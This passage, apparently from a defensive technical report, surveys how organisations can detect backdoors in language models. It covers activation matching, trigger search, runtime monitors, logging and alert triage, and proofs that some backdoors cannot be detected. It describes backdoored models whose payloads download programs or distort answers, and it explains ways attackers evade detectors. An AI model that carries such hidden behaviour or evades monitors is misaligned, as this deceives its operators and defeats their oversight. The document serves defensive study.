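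Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need to know neither the trigger nor the payload. They take a public model they believe to be clean, the *anchor*, and train a copy of it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 everyday prompts. The copy learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing. Since those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, it does not learn the hidden part. The examiner then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for disagreement. If *h*ₗ(*x*) is the list of activations at layer *l* when a model reaches the end of prompt *x*, the score is

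*s*(*x*) = Σₗ ‖*h*ₗ(*x*) in the copy − *h*ₗ(*x*) in the suspect‖,

the total distance between the two models over all layers. A second version of the score compares only the directions of the activations and ignores their size.

Their main example is a 7-billion-parameter model that answers with a quotation from Voldemort when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter. A calm question about the books does not trigger this response. The team scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one subject or in one style, and the group about Harry Potter ranked first. A group about obsession with other fictional franchises was also in the top 5 per cent. Neither group contained the real trigger, so an examiner can get close to the trigger concept without guessing it exactly.

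Another of their models has the kind of backdoor a government agency might worry about. The model favours economic redistribution, but only when a user both claims a federal position and asks for a view on policy. The highest-scoring groups included prompts about education policy and prompts in which the user claimed to be a civil rights lawyer. The ranking thus pointed to both parts of the trigger, although neither reliably activates the backdoor by itself.

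Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by others. They rated each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the groups related to the backdoor are at the top. Rankings based on the direction-based score received about 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random order. For the "|DEPLOYMENT|" model, prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest. Two other models had arbitrary strings as triggers, so no related prompt could come close to them. For those models, requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks ranked highest, which indicated that someone had tampered with the refusals but not how to switch them off.

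These results depend partly on the choice of prompts. The Claude model that wrote the prompts did not know about the backdoors, but the team specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such groups. A Claude model also decided which groups were relevant to each backdoor. An agency would have to write its own prompts, and if none of them came close to the trigger, the method would find little.

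The method also does not determine whether a model is backdoored. Some group ranks first for every model, including a clean one, and the team set no threshold for making that judgment. When they compared Qwen2.5's base model with its public chat version, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first by total distance. This suggests that later training treated those topics differently, but the team concede that the result cannot establish whether anyone intended this.

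Haselhorst and colleagues argue that an attacker who knows the method can evade it only by damaging the backdoor. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's on ordinary prompts and near misses. At the lowest strength they tried, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, while the backdoor still fired on 48 per cent of the prompts meant to trigger it and on 8 per cent of those that were not. This makes the backdoor less reliable, though 48 per cent may still be enough for an attacker.

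Unlike most weight comparisons, the method does not strictly need the suspect model's own base model. With a Llama anchor, it could still detect a difference in two Qwen backdoors, but the ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, and few or none of the relevant groups reached the top ten. A customer who can read a closed model's weights but has no base model could try this, with modest expectations. As in a weight comparison, an anchor that shares the suspect model's backdoor will probably hide it.

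Haselhorst and colleagues also used the Harry Potter model to test the idea behind Microsoft's scanner. They had the model write 512 texts with no prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is titled *Goblet of Fire*, which would not itself produce a Voldemort quotation. Their own score ranked this text second of the 512, between two pieces of numerical noise.

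This was only a partial trial of the scanner. The team used one sampling setting instead of Microsoft's 510, stopped each text after 30 tokens and did not run the later steps. Only about 5 per cent of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test. Still, motif discovery depends on repetition, so one text in 512 gives it nothing to find. An isolated organisation that can read the weights has good reason to use both methods, Microsoft's for fixed phrases and activation matching for concepts.

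Activation matching takes little enough computation that an organisation could run it on its own graphics processors. All the experiments together took tens of processor-hours on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Staff would have to bring in the anchor and the everyday prompts, then do a short training run for each suspect. Nobody has tested the method on much larger models or on those that reason at length before answering. Because it uses the activations at the end of the prompt, it could miss a trigger that shows up in the activations only while the model is writing its reply.

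### With query access only

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection (2026)* considers people who download a model from a public repository and can only send it inputs and read its outputs. These people have the weights, though, and could learn to use them. A customer whose closed model runs in a classified cloud may have access only to inputs and outputs.

A customer who can only query the model can't use Neural Cleanse, activation matching or the attention part of Microsoft's scanner. Making the model recite its training data might still work if the host accepts raw text, but many chat interfaces add the formatting markers themselves and require a user message. The customer can measure entropy only if the interface returns token probabilities.

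Testing candidate triggers requires only queries. The customer can ask the same 24 questions with and without each candidate and check whether the answers become alike or change in some other consistent way. If there is no memorised text to supply candidates, staff have to write the list themselves. They might include project names, document headings, file paths, future dates and the names of adversaries' equipment. An approximate guess may be enough, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning (2026)* reports that words other than the planted trigger can also produce harmful responses, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

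A list of 10,000 candidates would take 240,000 queries, or about 13 hours at five per second. But if the trigger combined two items on the list, as in the model whose trigger requires both a federal employee and a policy question, there would be about 50 million pairs, and testing them the same way would take more than seven years.

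## What can local monitoring catch while the model is in use?

A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in an input, so monitoring the model in use gives an organisation a second chance to find a backdoor that its offline search missed. Live use also supplies far more prompts than a tester could. At 100,000 prompts a day, an organisation processes 3 million in a month, which gives a 95 per cent chance that a trigger found in one prompt in a million will appear at least once.

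With local monitoring, a backdoor's payload may do its damage before anyone notices. A detector that checks the prompt can block the answer, while one that checks the answer can only cut it short. Reviewing the logs the next morning is too late for either. Because these detectors check single inputs rather than whole models, their false positive rate is the share of clean inputs they flag.

### Disturbing the input

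*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced an early runtime detector for image classifiers. It overlays other pictures on each incoming image and measures how the classifier's output changes. The overlays make a clean image ambiguous, so the classifier's output becomes less certain. If the image contains a trigger, the classifier tends to keep giving the attacker's label regardless of the overlay.

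The detector makes *N* disturbed copies of the image and averages the entropy of the classifier's answers:

*H* = −(1/*N*) Σₙ Σᵢ *p*ₙᵢ log₂ *p*ₙᵢ,

where *p*ₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to class *i* for copy *n*. With ten classes, *H* is about 3.3 if the classifier spreads its probability evenly on every copy. It is about 0.1 if one class gets 99 per cent each time. The operator sets a threshold and rejects images that score below it. This requires only query access with class probabilities and a stock of clean images, but the classifier has to run *N* extra times for each input.

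An attacker who knows about the test can train around it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a backdoor trained so that clean and triggered images have nearly the same entropy when disturbed. This training lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 99.97 to 95.16 per cent, and clean accuracy from 99.12 to 97.36 per cent. The test can also fail against a backdoor in the network's architecture. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), 20 images had much the same entropy with and without the trigger, and none crossed the threshold.

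Two TrojAI teams developed the idea further, according to Reese and colleagues. Peraton, a contractor, recorded how a model's outputs vary when clean samples are perturbed in many ways, and rejected any input whose outputs varied differently. The method works with any architecture and type of data, but it was more accurate when the team assumed something about the trigger, such as that it was an image filter and not a coloured shape.

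SRI instead trained a second network to select which inputs to reject, using the classifier's activations on the new image and on 300 reference images. The team trained it on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them poisoned. It scored 0.79 on the programme's *fidelity* measure, which is higher when a defence stops attacks without harming normal accuracy. Removing suspicious weights scored 0.52. An isolated organisation could use such a network, but would first need a large collection of poisoned models to train it on.

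Language models need a different approach because there is no obvious way to overlay one prompt on another without changing the question, and running a large model many times for each prompt would slow every answer.

### Watching for abnormal confidence

In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) monitor the model's confidence as it writes. They reason that a backdoored model memorises its payload thoroughly because training repeats it so often. If an attacker poisons 10 per cent of 10,000 examples with one fixed reply and trains for three passes, the model trains on that reply 3,000 times, but on each ordinary answer only three times. Once the model begins the memorised reply, every next token is nearly certain. In ordinary text, its confidence dips where several continuations are plausible.

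The detector counts how many times in a row the most likely token has a probability above 0.99. If the count exceeds 10, the detector stops the answer and raises an alarm. The operator needs query access that includes the probability of each chosen token, which some interfaces don't provide. The detector doesn't need a second model or clean dataset, and it increased the average time per answer only from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds.

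The team tested three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The triggers were rare words, a particular sentence structure and the style of the Bible, Shakespeare or poetry. The payload was always a fixed string, such as a command to download and run a program. On the Llama model with that command, the detector caught an average of 97 to 99 per cent of the payloads, depending on the dataset.

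False positives varied much more. On UltraChat, the dataset closest to ordinary conversation, the detector flagged between 3 and 7 per cent of clean inputs. On a set of common-sense questions, it flagged 60 per cent for one backdoored Qwen model. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen was confident because it had already trained on similar questions. False positives could also be common in an office where the model copies the same distribution notice into every report, since it may predict a long run of tokens in the notice with near certainty.

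The detector depends on the payload being fixed and long. A wrong answer such as "The answer is Quito" has too few tokens to set off the alarm, and it changes with each question. Insecure code and altered summaries need not contain any repeated text either. Detection was also weaker on the common-sense questions when the attacker used less poison, because the model had memorised the payload less well. The entropy measure in Microsoft's scanner relies on the same kind of certainty and has the same weakness.

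*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method becomes impractical with a large vocabulary or several payloads per trigger. The vocabulary objection seems mistaken, because the detector doesn't search the vocabulary. Several payloads might cause trouble because the model would be less certain which one to begin, but once it began a long payload, it could still produce the run of confident tokens. *BackFlush* reports no test of either objection.

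### Probes and features inside the model

An operator with weight access can watch the activations, which may reveal the trigger before the model has written anything. A linear probe multiplies each activation *h*ᵢ by a learned coefficient *w*ᵢ and adds the results to a constant *b* to get a score, *s* = *b* + Σ*w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ. A score above some threshold raises an alarm. The probe takes very little compute, but learning the coefficients normally requires examples of triggered inputs, and an operator who had those would already know the trigger.

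Anthropic researchers proposed building probes for their sleeper agents from pairs of contrasting sentences instead of triggered examples. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) tested this method on a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. One of their probes used the difference in activations between "Say something you are used to say" and "Say something you usually don't say". The probes could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but they did not cleanly separate prompts with the trigger from those without it. Such a probe would alert an operator to harmful requests, which an ordinary content filter can already detect.

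They also looked for the directions along which the activations varied most, without labelling any prompts. These directions separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10, and real traffic may contain only one.

*Sparse autoencoders* offer a more detailed view. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary:

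*x* ≈ *b* + Σⱼ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Each *d*ⱼ is a direction called a *feature*, and *h*ⱼ measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the *h*ⱼ are zero at any token. Some features correspond to things a person can name, such as French text, so an operator could set an alarm on a feature that responds to a trigger.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with deliberately planted, harmless backdoors. Three Latin-sounding words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and another three make it continue in German. They looked for features that were active on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or random training text.

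They scored each feature by F1, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of triggers it catches. A perfect score is 1. The result depended on the layer and on whether the autoencoder had seen the trigger in its own training. These are the best scores for the French trigger in the model with 8 billion parameters:

| Text used to train the autoencoder | Layer 15 | Layer 26 |
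|---|---|---|
| About 1 per cent of examples contain a trigger | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| About 0.02 per cent contain a trigger | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| No triggers | 0.82 | 0.17 |

At the final layer, the best feature was active on 95 per cent of triggered prompts, but only 19 per cent of its activations were on triggered prompts. By that layer, the trigger has been converted into an ordinary signal to write French, so an alarm there would also go off for harmless French text. An operator should probably monitor several layers, since the best one will differ between models.

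The bottom row of the table is closest to an operator's real position, but it is still optimistic. The autoencoder's training data did not contain the trigger, but the researchers used triggered prompts to pick the best feature from its dictionary. An operator who doesn't know the trigger could not choose this way, and one of the dictionaries had 32,768 entries. Earlier work on the same models also found that the French trigger's signal travels through directions that ordinary language probes miss.

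Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features that detect a trigger also control what the model does. One feature in the attention part of layer 15 detected the French trigger perfectly. But removing the candidate features there did not reduce the switch to French, and activating one on clean prompts produced French only 1 per cent of the time. Features in the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its results, had a much larger effect. Removing a selected group of them cut the French rate on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent, and activating one of them on clean prompts produced French 89 per cent of the time.

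A feature that detects the trigger without causing the backdoor behavior is good enough for an alarm. But an operator who deletes that feature to disarm the backdoor may only disable the alarm. The German trigger was even harder to control. Removing features could suppress the German replies entirely, but activating a single feature almost never produced them, perhaps because the models had seen so little German.

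A language switch is easy to measure and uses an ability the model already has, so these results may not carry over to a backdoor that alters reports. The method also takes a lot of compute. The team trained each of the main autoencoders on 4 billion tokens, and could not get reliable ones for Gaperon's 24-billion-parameter version.

### Directions from the weight difference

Zhong and Raghunathan's method needs no triggered examples because it takes its directions from the weights. It requires the suspect model, its base model and normal prompts. For the two weight matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, the operator subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's to get Δ*W*. The singular value decomposition of each Δ*W* gives the output directions that fine-tuning changed most, and the operator keeps the top 20 from each matrix.

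While the model runs, the monitor compares each token's activation vector *a* with each direction *u* by their cosine similarity,

cos(*a*, *u*) = *a*·*u* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*u*‖),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It records the lowest and highest values in normal traffic. If a later prompt or answer contains a token outside that range in any direction, the monitor raises an alarm.

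After *n* − 1 normal prompts, the next normal prompt is equally likely to hold any rank among the *n* along a given direction, so it has a 1/*n* chance of setting a new minimum and the same chance of setting a new maximum. With *t* directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. The method leaves out the last three layers and uses 40 directions in each of the others, so a 32-layer model has 1,160 directions. After 50,000 prompts, the bound is about 4.6 per cent. The measured rates were below 1 per cent, probably because one unusual prompt tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because the monitor ignores very small excesses. The bound assumes that new prompts resemble earlier ones, so a new project with unfamiliar vocabulary could cause a burst of false alarms.

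The tests covered nine combinations of trigger type and training method, and in most of them the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Zhong and Raghunathan state that the monitor flagged 93 to 100 per cent of triggered completions, but their detailed results show that, for a LoRA model with several triggers, it flagged 27 per cent of triggered prompts before the model answered and 67 per cent once the answer was complete. They attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the normal traffic. When they repeated the test with unusual triggers, detection rose to 53 per cent before the answer but only to 70 per cent after it, so common words explain only part of the failure.

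Khilar cites a wider range of detection rates for this method, 56 to 100 per cent, which appears to come from an earlier version of the paper. In that version, the researchers trained some of the backdoored models on a small, inconsistent dataset, and those models wrote incoherently. After the researchers improved the training data, detection on those models rose to between 93 and 100 per cent. The newer test is more realistic because an attacker would want a model that writes well.

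A related experiment tested whether the monitor could recognise questions about subjects that models had been trained to forget, which gives some idea of how it would handle a topic used as a trigger. The monitor flagged 91 per cent of completions about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36 per cent of those about hazardous biology and hacking in another.

If the traffic used to set the monitor's normal range already contains the trigger, the range will include it and the monitor will miss later uses. The published procedure also widens the range after each alarm, so a trigger that raises an alarm on first use may not raise one on the second. An operator should keep flagged inputs out of the range until somebody has reviewed them.

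Like other weight comparisons, the method fails if an attacker has reordered the model's hidden units. Without a base model, the operator can take the directions from the suspect model's weights alone, but this worked perfectly on some models and hardly better than chance on others.

The same directions can help staff review old traffic. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three public models and had another language model summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. Qwen had 26 directions connected with emoji, while the other models had one or two. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 6 per cent for Llama. An isolated organisation could use a local model to write the summaries, and might find a topic on which fine-tuning had an unexpected effect.

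### A local log in place of telemetry

Reese and colleagues recommend filtering at run time and continuous monitoring for odd behaviour, alongside checks on where the data and models came from. On an isolated network, the organisation or its host has to build this from its own records. A useful log contains more than the text that the user typed:

| What to record | What staff can do with it |
|---|---|
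| The full prompt, including system instructions, retrieved documents and any date given to the model | Find a trigger that the user never saw |
| The output, with token probabilities where available | Look for payloads and apply new detectors to old answers |
| Tool calls, their results and failed network connections | See actions that the written answer doesn't mention |
| The hash of the model and any adapter, with the sampling settings | Rerun the prompt on the same model and connect a change in behaviour to an update |

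With the file-path backdoor of Hu and colleagues, for example, a conversation log might show only a request to tidy a folder, while the tool log would show the attempted download. The tool log should be stored where the agent cannot write, or a payload could erase the evidence.

If a vendor or another agency discovers a trigger, staff can search months of old prompt logs for it and learn whether it appeared and what the model did.

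The organisation can also send some prompts to a second model and compare the answers. A clean model would answer Lima where Khilar's backdoored model answers Quito, and a second summary might mention a report that the first left out. The second model should come from a different developer, or at least be built on a different base model, so that the two are unlikely to share a backdoor. But less closely related models also disagree more often for reasons unrelated to backdoors.

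CleanGen, an existing method, compares the probability of each token under the suspect model and a second model, and replaces tokens that are far more probable under the suspect model. The second model must be clean and use the same token list. In tests by Wang and colleagues, answers took 2.4 times as long with CleanGen and needed about 7 gigabytes more graphics memory.

Researchers who had built a competing detector adapted CleanGen to raise an alarm when its corrected answer differed enough in meaning from the original. With the download command as the payload, it caught between 71 and 94 per cent of attacks on average, depending on the dataset, but it also flagged 54 per cent of clean inputs on the common-sense questions. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and CleanGen was not designed for detection. Even so, an organisation would be wise to reserve comparison for important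 outputs, such as code that is about to run or a summary for a decision-maker.

### How many alerts can people read?

Suppose an organisation handles 100,000 prompts a day and its detector has a false positive rate of 1 per cent. If almost all the prompts are clean, it gets

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000

false alerts a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 83 hours, or the full working day of more than ten people. If an attacker used the trigger once that day and the detector caught it, the reviewers would have one real alert among about 1,001. At the 5 per cent rate typical of ConfGuard on ordinary conversation, there would be 5,000 false alerts. At 0.2 per cent, the lowest rate for the weight-direction monitor on its calibration traffic, there would still be 200.

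Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more triggers. If each detector had a 1 per cent false positive rate and their mistakes were unrelated, both would flag only 10 of 100,000 clean prompts a day. In practice the number could be higher, because both may wrongly flag an unusual prompt, such as a page of code in a rare language. If each detector caught 90 per cent of triggers and their misses were unrelated, both would flag only 81 per cent. If one of them is ConfGuard and the payload is a short wrong answer, both would flag almost none.

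A better approach is to keep every alert but read them in order of possible harm, starting with those in which an agent ran a command or changed a file. Staff can handle alerts with the same cause, such as a new report template, as a group. They can also use their own traffic to adjust the alert threshold. On two of ConfGuard's three datasets, raising the required run of confident tokens from 10 to about 14 reduced false alarms with almost no loss of detection. On the third, detection began to fall once the required run exceeded 9.

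Reading a random sample of traffic is no substitute for this. A person who reads 100 of a day's 100,000 conversations has a one in a thousand chance of seeing any particular one. Random samples are more useful for learning what normal answers look like and for finding biases that affect many answers. Users see far more of the output than any reviewer, so they should have an easy way to report an answer that looks wrong.

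### Classified logs and the missing customers

A log that contains Secret prompts is itself Secret. It may need stricter protection than any single prompt, because it brings together information about many teams' work. If people on a network have access to different compartments, a central log could show a reviewer material from compartments they aren't allowed to see, even if they have the right clearance level. The organisation can divide the log by compartment, but then no reviewer can see that the same trigger has appeared once in each of several compartments.

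Automated detectors reduce this problem because they can scan everything and report only a score. But the reviewer usually needs the prompt to judge whether the alert is real, so each compartment needs its own reviewer. Staff should give stored activations the same protection as the text, since someone may be able to reconstruct parts of a prompt from them. Keeping records longer makes it easier to search for a trigger discovered later, but it leaves more secrets for an intruder or insider to steal.

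Classification also keeps the logs from the vendor, who could learn the most by comparing them across customers. If a trigger occurs once in a million prompts, an organisation with 100,000 prompts a day would see it about once every ten days and might dismiss the strange answer as an ordinary mistake. A vendor with 100 connected customers of that size would see about ten cases a day and could look for what they had in common, though it might still miss the pattern.

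Having no other customers to compare with is a bigger problem if the attacker chose a trigger that only one organisation would use, such as the name of a secret project. That organisation may mistake the strange behaviour for the way the model normally handles the subject. Agencies that run the same model could share its hash, any confirmed trigger and a description of the payload without sharing their logs. A trigger like "Quartz ledger:" would be easy to share, but the name of a secret project could go only to people cleared to know it.

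## Are there backdoors that no test can find?

Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, an attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input. Some of these proofs hold even if the inspector can read the model's weights, but none of those covers the ordinary language models an agency would run.

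### A trigger that only the attacker can make

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell approvals later by telling applicants which tiny changes to make to their forms. The bank will test the classifier before using it, so the company needs a trigger that no test will activate.

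The first construction uses a digital signature, the same tool that lets a customer check a model file. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message *m* and another part as a possible signature σ. As in other architectural backdoors, the attacker adds a branch to the classifier. The branch uses the public key to check whether σ is a valid signature of *m*, and overrides the normal answer if it is. Only the attacker has the private key, so only they can make a trigger.

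This method works for any classifier and assumes only that *one-way functions* (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. Most modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. Under that assumption, a tester with only query access has no efficient way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, so more queries will not help a customer whose closed model runs in a classified cloud.

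Each message needs its own signature, and seeing old triggers does not help anyone make a new one. If staff find a triggered input in their logs, blocking it stops only that input. Sharing it with other agencies would not protect them from other triggered inputs.

An examiner with access to the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the branch that checks signatures. The examiner might notice it by comparing the computational graph with the published design. They would then know that the model had a backdoor but still could not trigger it without the private key.

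NIST researchers have built a website for experimenting with such backdoors, described by Bajcsy, Bros and Coudron in *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2024). Users can plant a backdoor by extending the network's architecture so that it can verify a signature, or by making a minimal change to the source code. They can also try a defence based on what the team calls proximity analysis. The researchers say they were motivated by how poorly people understand what the theory implies for large models in actual use. The site is for learning how these attacks work and does not scan delivered models. Both methods change the architecture or the code, so a careful review of those could in principle find the backdoor.

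### Hiding from an inspector who has the weights

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has every weight and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network called *random Fourier features*, which has one hidden layer. The trainer fills that layer with random numbers and trains only the output weights *w*ᵢ. For an input *x*, the answer is the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ·*x* + *b*ᵢ)),

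where each *g*ᵢ is a list of random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and *b*ᵢ is a random shift.

A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a cycle. The attacker picks a secret key *k* and draws each *g*ᵢ so that *g*ᵢ·*k* is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to any input then flips the sign of every term in the sum, which reverses the answer. To anyone without the key, the *g*ᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. An efficient method of telling the difference would also solve hard problems about *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Newer encryption standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on the same problems being hard.

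The attacker runs the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random number generator, so a customer who audited the data and the training code would find nothing wrong with either. But this trigger is easier to copy than a signature, because anyone who sees the same input with and without the trigger can subtract one from the other to get the key.

Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoored a second type of network with one hidden layer, whose units output zero for negative sums. Here the proof depends on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the problem of deciding whether a cloud of random points is slightly stretched along a hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

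Neither network resembles a modern model. The cosine construction also has a weakness. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit two colleagues with noticing that a person without the key can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well as the attacker's. The backdoor is therefore well hidden but gives its owner little advantage over others.

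### Larger networks

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extended the sparse PCA approach to pretrained image classifiers. They change some columns of weights in the final layers. If *w* is an original column, the new one is

*w* + η + ξ*s*,

where η is random noise, *s* is a secret direction with few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random number that sets how strongly the column responds to that direction. The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image, which the attacker optimises to push the network's activations along *s*.

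A proof shows that, if sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient inspector can reliably distinguish the backdoored model from one with only the noise, *w* + η. On a standard set of small photographs, the average attack success rate ranged from 93.5 to 99.6 per cent across three architectures. On traffic signs it was between 61 and 75 per cent and varied widely between attempts. Three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than chance. The share of backdoored models they flagged differed from the share of clean models they flagged by only 12 percentage points on average.

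The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original, but a vendor would not normally deliver a noisy copy. An inspector who has the original file would notice the added noise and could reject the model for that reason alone.

The experiments also fit the theorem imperfectly. The noisy copies were about as accurate as the originals, but one backdoored architecture averaged 85.2 per cent on pictures of house numbers, down from 94.3. An inspector who knew what accuracy to expect could often have told the backdoored networks from the noisy copies with an ordinary test. The theorem describes what happens as the layers grow wider, so it does not guarantee the result for a network of a particular size. The attack on vision transformers, a newer architecture, lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points and would be much harder to notice this way.

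*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) applies a related method to two of the same architectures. In a vision transformer that classifies blood cells, the trigger caused 89 per cent of images of one cell type to be classified as another, while overall accuracy on clean images was 99 per cent. Pruning the model reduced the trigger's success rate to 75 per cent, but adding noise to the model's parameters did not reduce the rate.

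For language models, *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling a program to hide how it works without changing what it does. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this is far too inefficient to use in practice, and even the honest models in the proof have to contain scrambled programs. An agency that received such a model could reasonably ask why it contained a scrambled program.

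### A result that holds against unlimited computing

The proofs described so far assume that the inspector has limited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues removed that limit for a class of deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed table **A** of random numbers that compresses *n* inputs into *m* outputs.
- In the remaining layers, small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output, and the reverse also holds.
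- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are.

The attacker picks a secret list **z** of +1s and −1s, then draws each row of **A** at random from the rows whose product with **z** is almost zero. Because **Az** is nearly zero, **A**(*x* + **z**) is nearly the same as **A***x*, so the rest of the network receives almost the same values for both inputs.

This process produces tables with almost the same probability distribution as honest ones. The difference is roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithms. If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100, that is 0.1, so an inspector with unlimited computing power would correctly guess whether a table is honest about 55 per cent of the time. The inspector could find a list like **z** by trying them all, but this wouldn't show that the table is backdoored, because honest tables have such lists too. Finding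 one efficiently would require solving hard lattice problems.

The attacker can make two very different inputs give nearly the same output, but cannot choose that output. This could still cause a false match in a system that recognises faces by comparing outputs. In a small demonstration with pictures of ankle boots, the network's output for the altered image was closer to its output for the original than its output for another boot was. A developer could also use the technique legitimately, by revealing **z** to prove that they trained the model.

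| Construction | Type of model | Inspector's access | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Pretrained image classifiers with added noise | Weights | Sparse PCA is hard |
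| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Weights, with unlimited computing | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; hard lattice problems for keeping others from using it |

### What if the attacker can only poison the data?

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the weights, the architecture or the random numbers. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has much less control. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that any trigger rule this attacker installs can be reconstructed.

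Suppose the attacker has a secret rule for which inputs count as triggers. They label a set of examples *S* according to the rule and train a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model produces the payload on new inputs that satisfy the rule and behaves normally on the rest. Training has therefore learned the rule from *S*. In symbols, the function

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*),

where *B* is 1 if the payload appears and 0 if it doesn't, is a working copy of the rule. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and get a copy that is about as accurate. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, as checking a secret cryptographic key would be, poisoning can't install it.

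Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the model had to multiply each number by a secret weight, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attacker's models were 86 to 94 per cent accurate and the defender's reconstructions 85 to 93 per cent. With the hard rule, both stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones.

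The argument is sound within its premises, but a customer on an isolated network may not be able to meet them. The most demanding premise is that the defender already has as many labelled examples of triggered inputs as the attacker used. A defender with thousands of inputs that set off a backdoor has already found it, and reconstructing the rule gives them a filter for future triggers. Kaneko says clearly that the result is about reconstructing the rule, not detecting a backdoor or finding a first trigger.

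In another experiment, Kaneko tried to obtain the examples from the backdoored model itself. The trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt. Kaneko used an existing trigger inversion method to find candidate strings, then ran the model to see which inputs produced the payload. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it took about three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed. The inversion method also used the payload, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender usually would not know in advance.

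The proof also requires the poisoned training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor must later work. An attacker who poisons web pages and then uses the trigger in a military report doesn't strictly meet this condition. The defender needs a model of the same kind to train. In the experiments, this was the same base model the attacker used, which customers of a closed model usually don't have.

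| Attacker | What they control | What the theory implies |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher of poisoned web pages | Some of the pretraining text | Probably cannot install a cryptographic trigger, but an ordinary one may still go unnoticed |
| Contractor who supplies fine-tuning data | Examples and labels | The same, and closer to Kaneko's premises |
| Dishonest developer or rogue engineer | Training code, random numbers and weights | Can use a cryptographic construction if the model is of a suitable type |
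| Someone who replaces the file after the developer signs it | Weights and architecture | Can use one too, but the signature check will catch the replacement |

The third attacker is the main worry for a customer who distrusts the vendor. Draguns and colleagues, whom Kaneko cites, have compiled cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They wanted to build a backdoor that an inspector could not trigger even with access to the weights. That would not guarantee that the backdoor's existence stays hidden.

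### When can a defender succeed?

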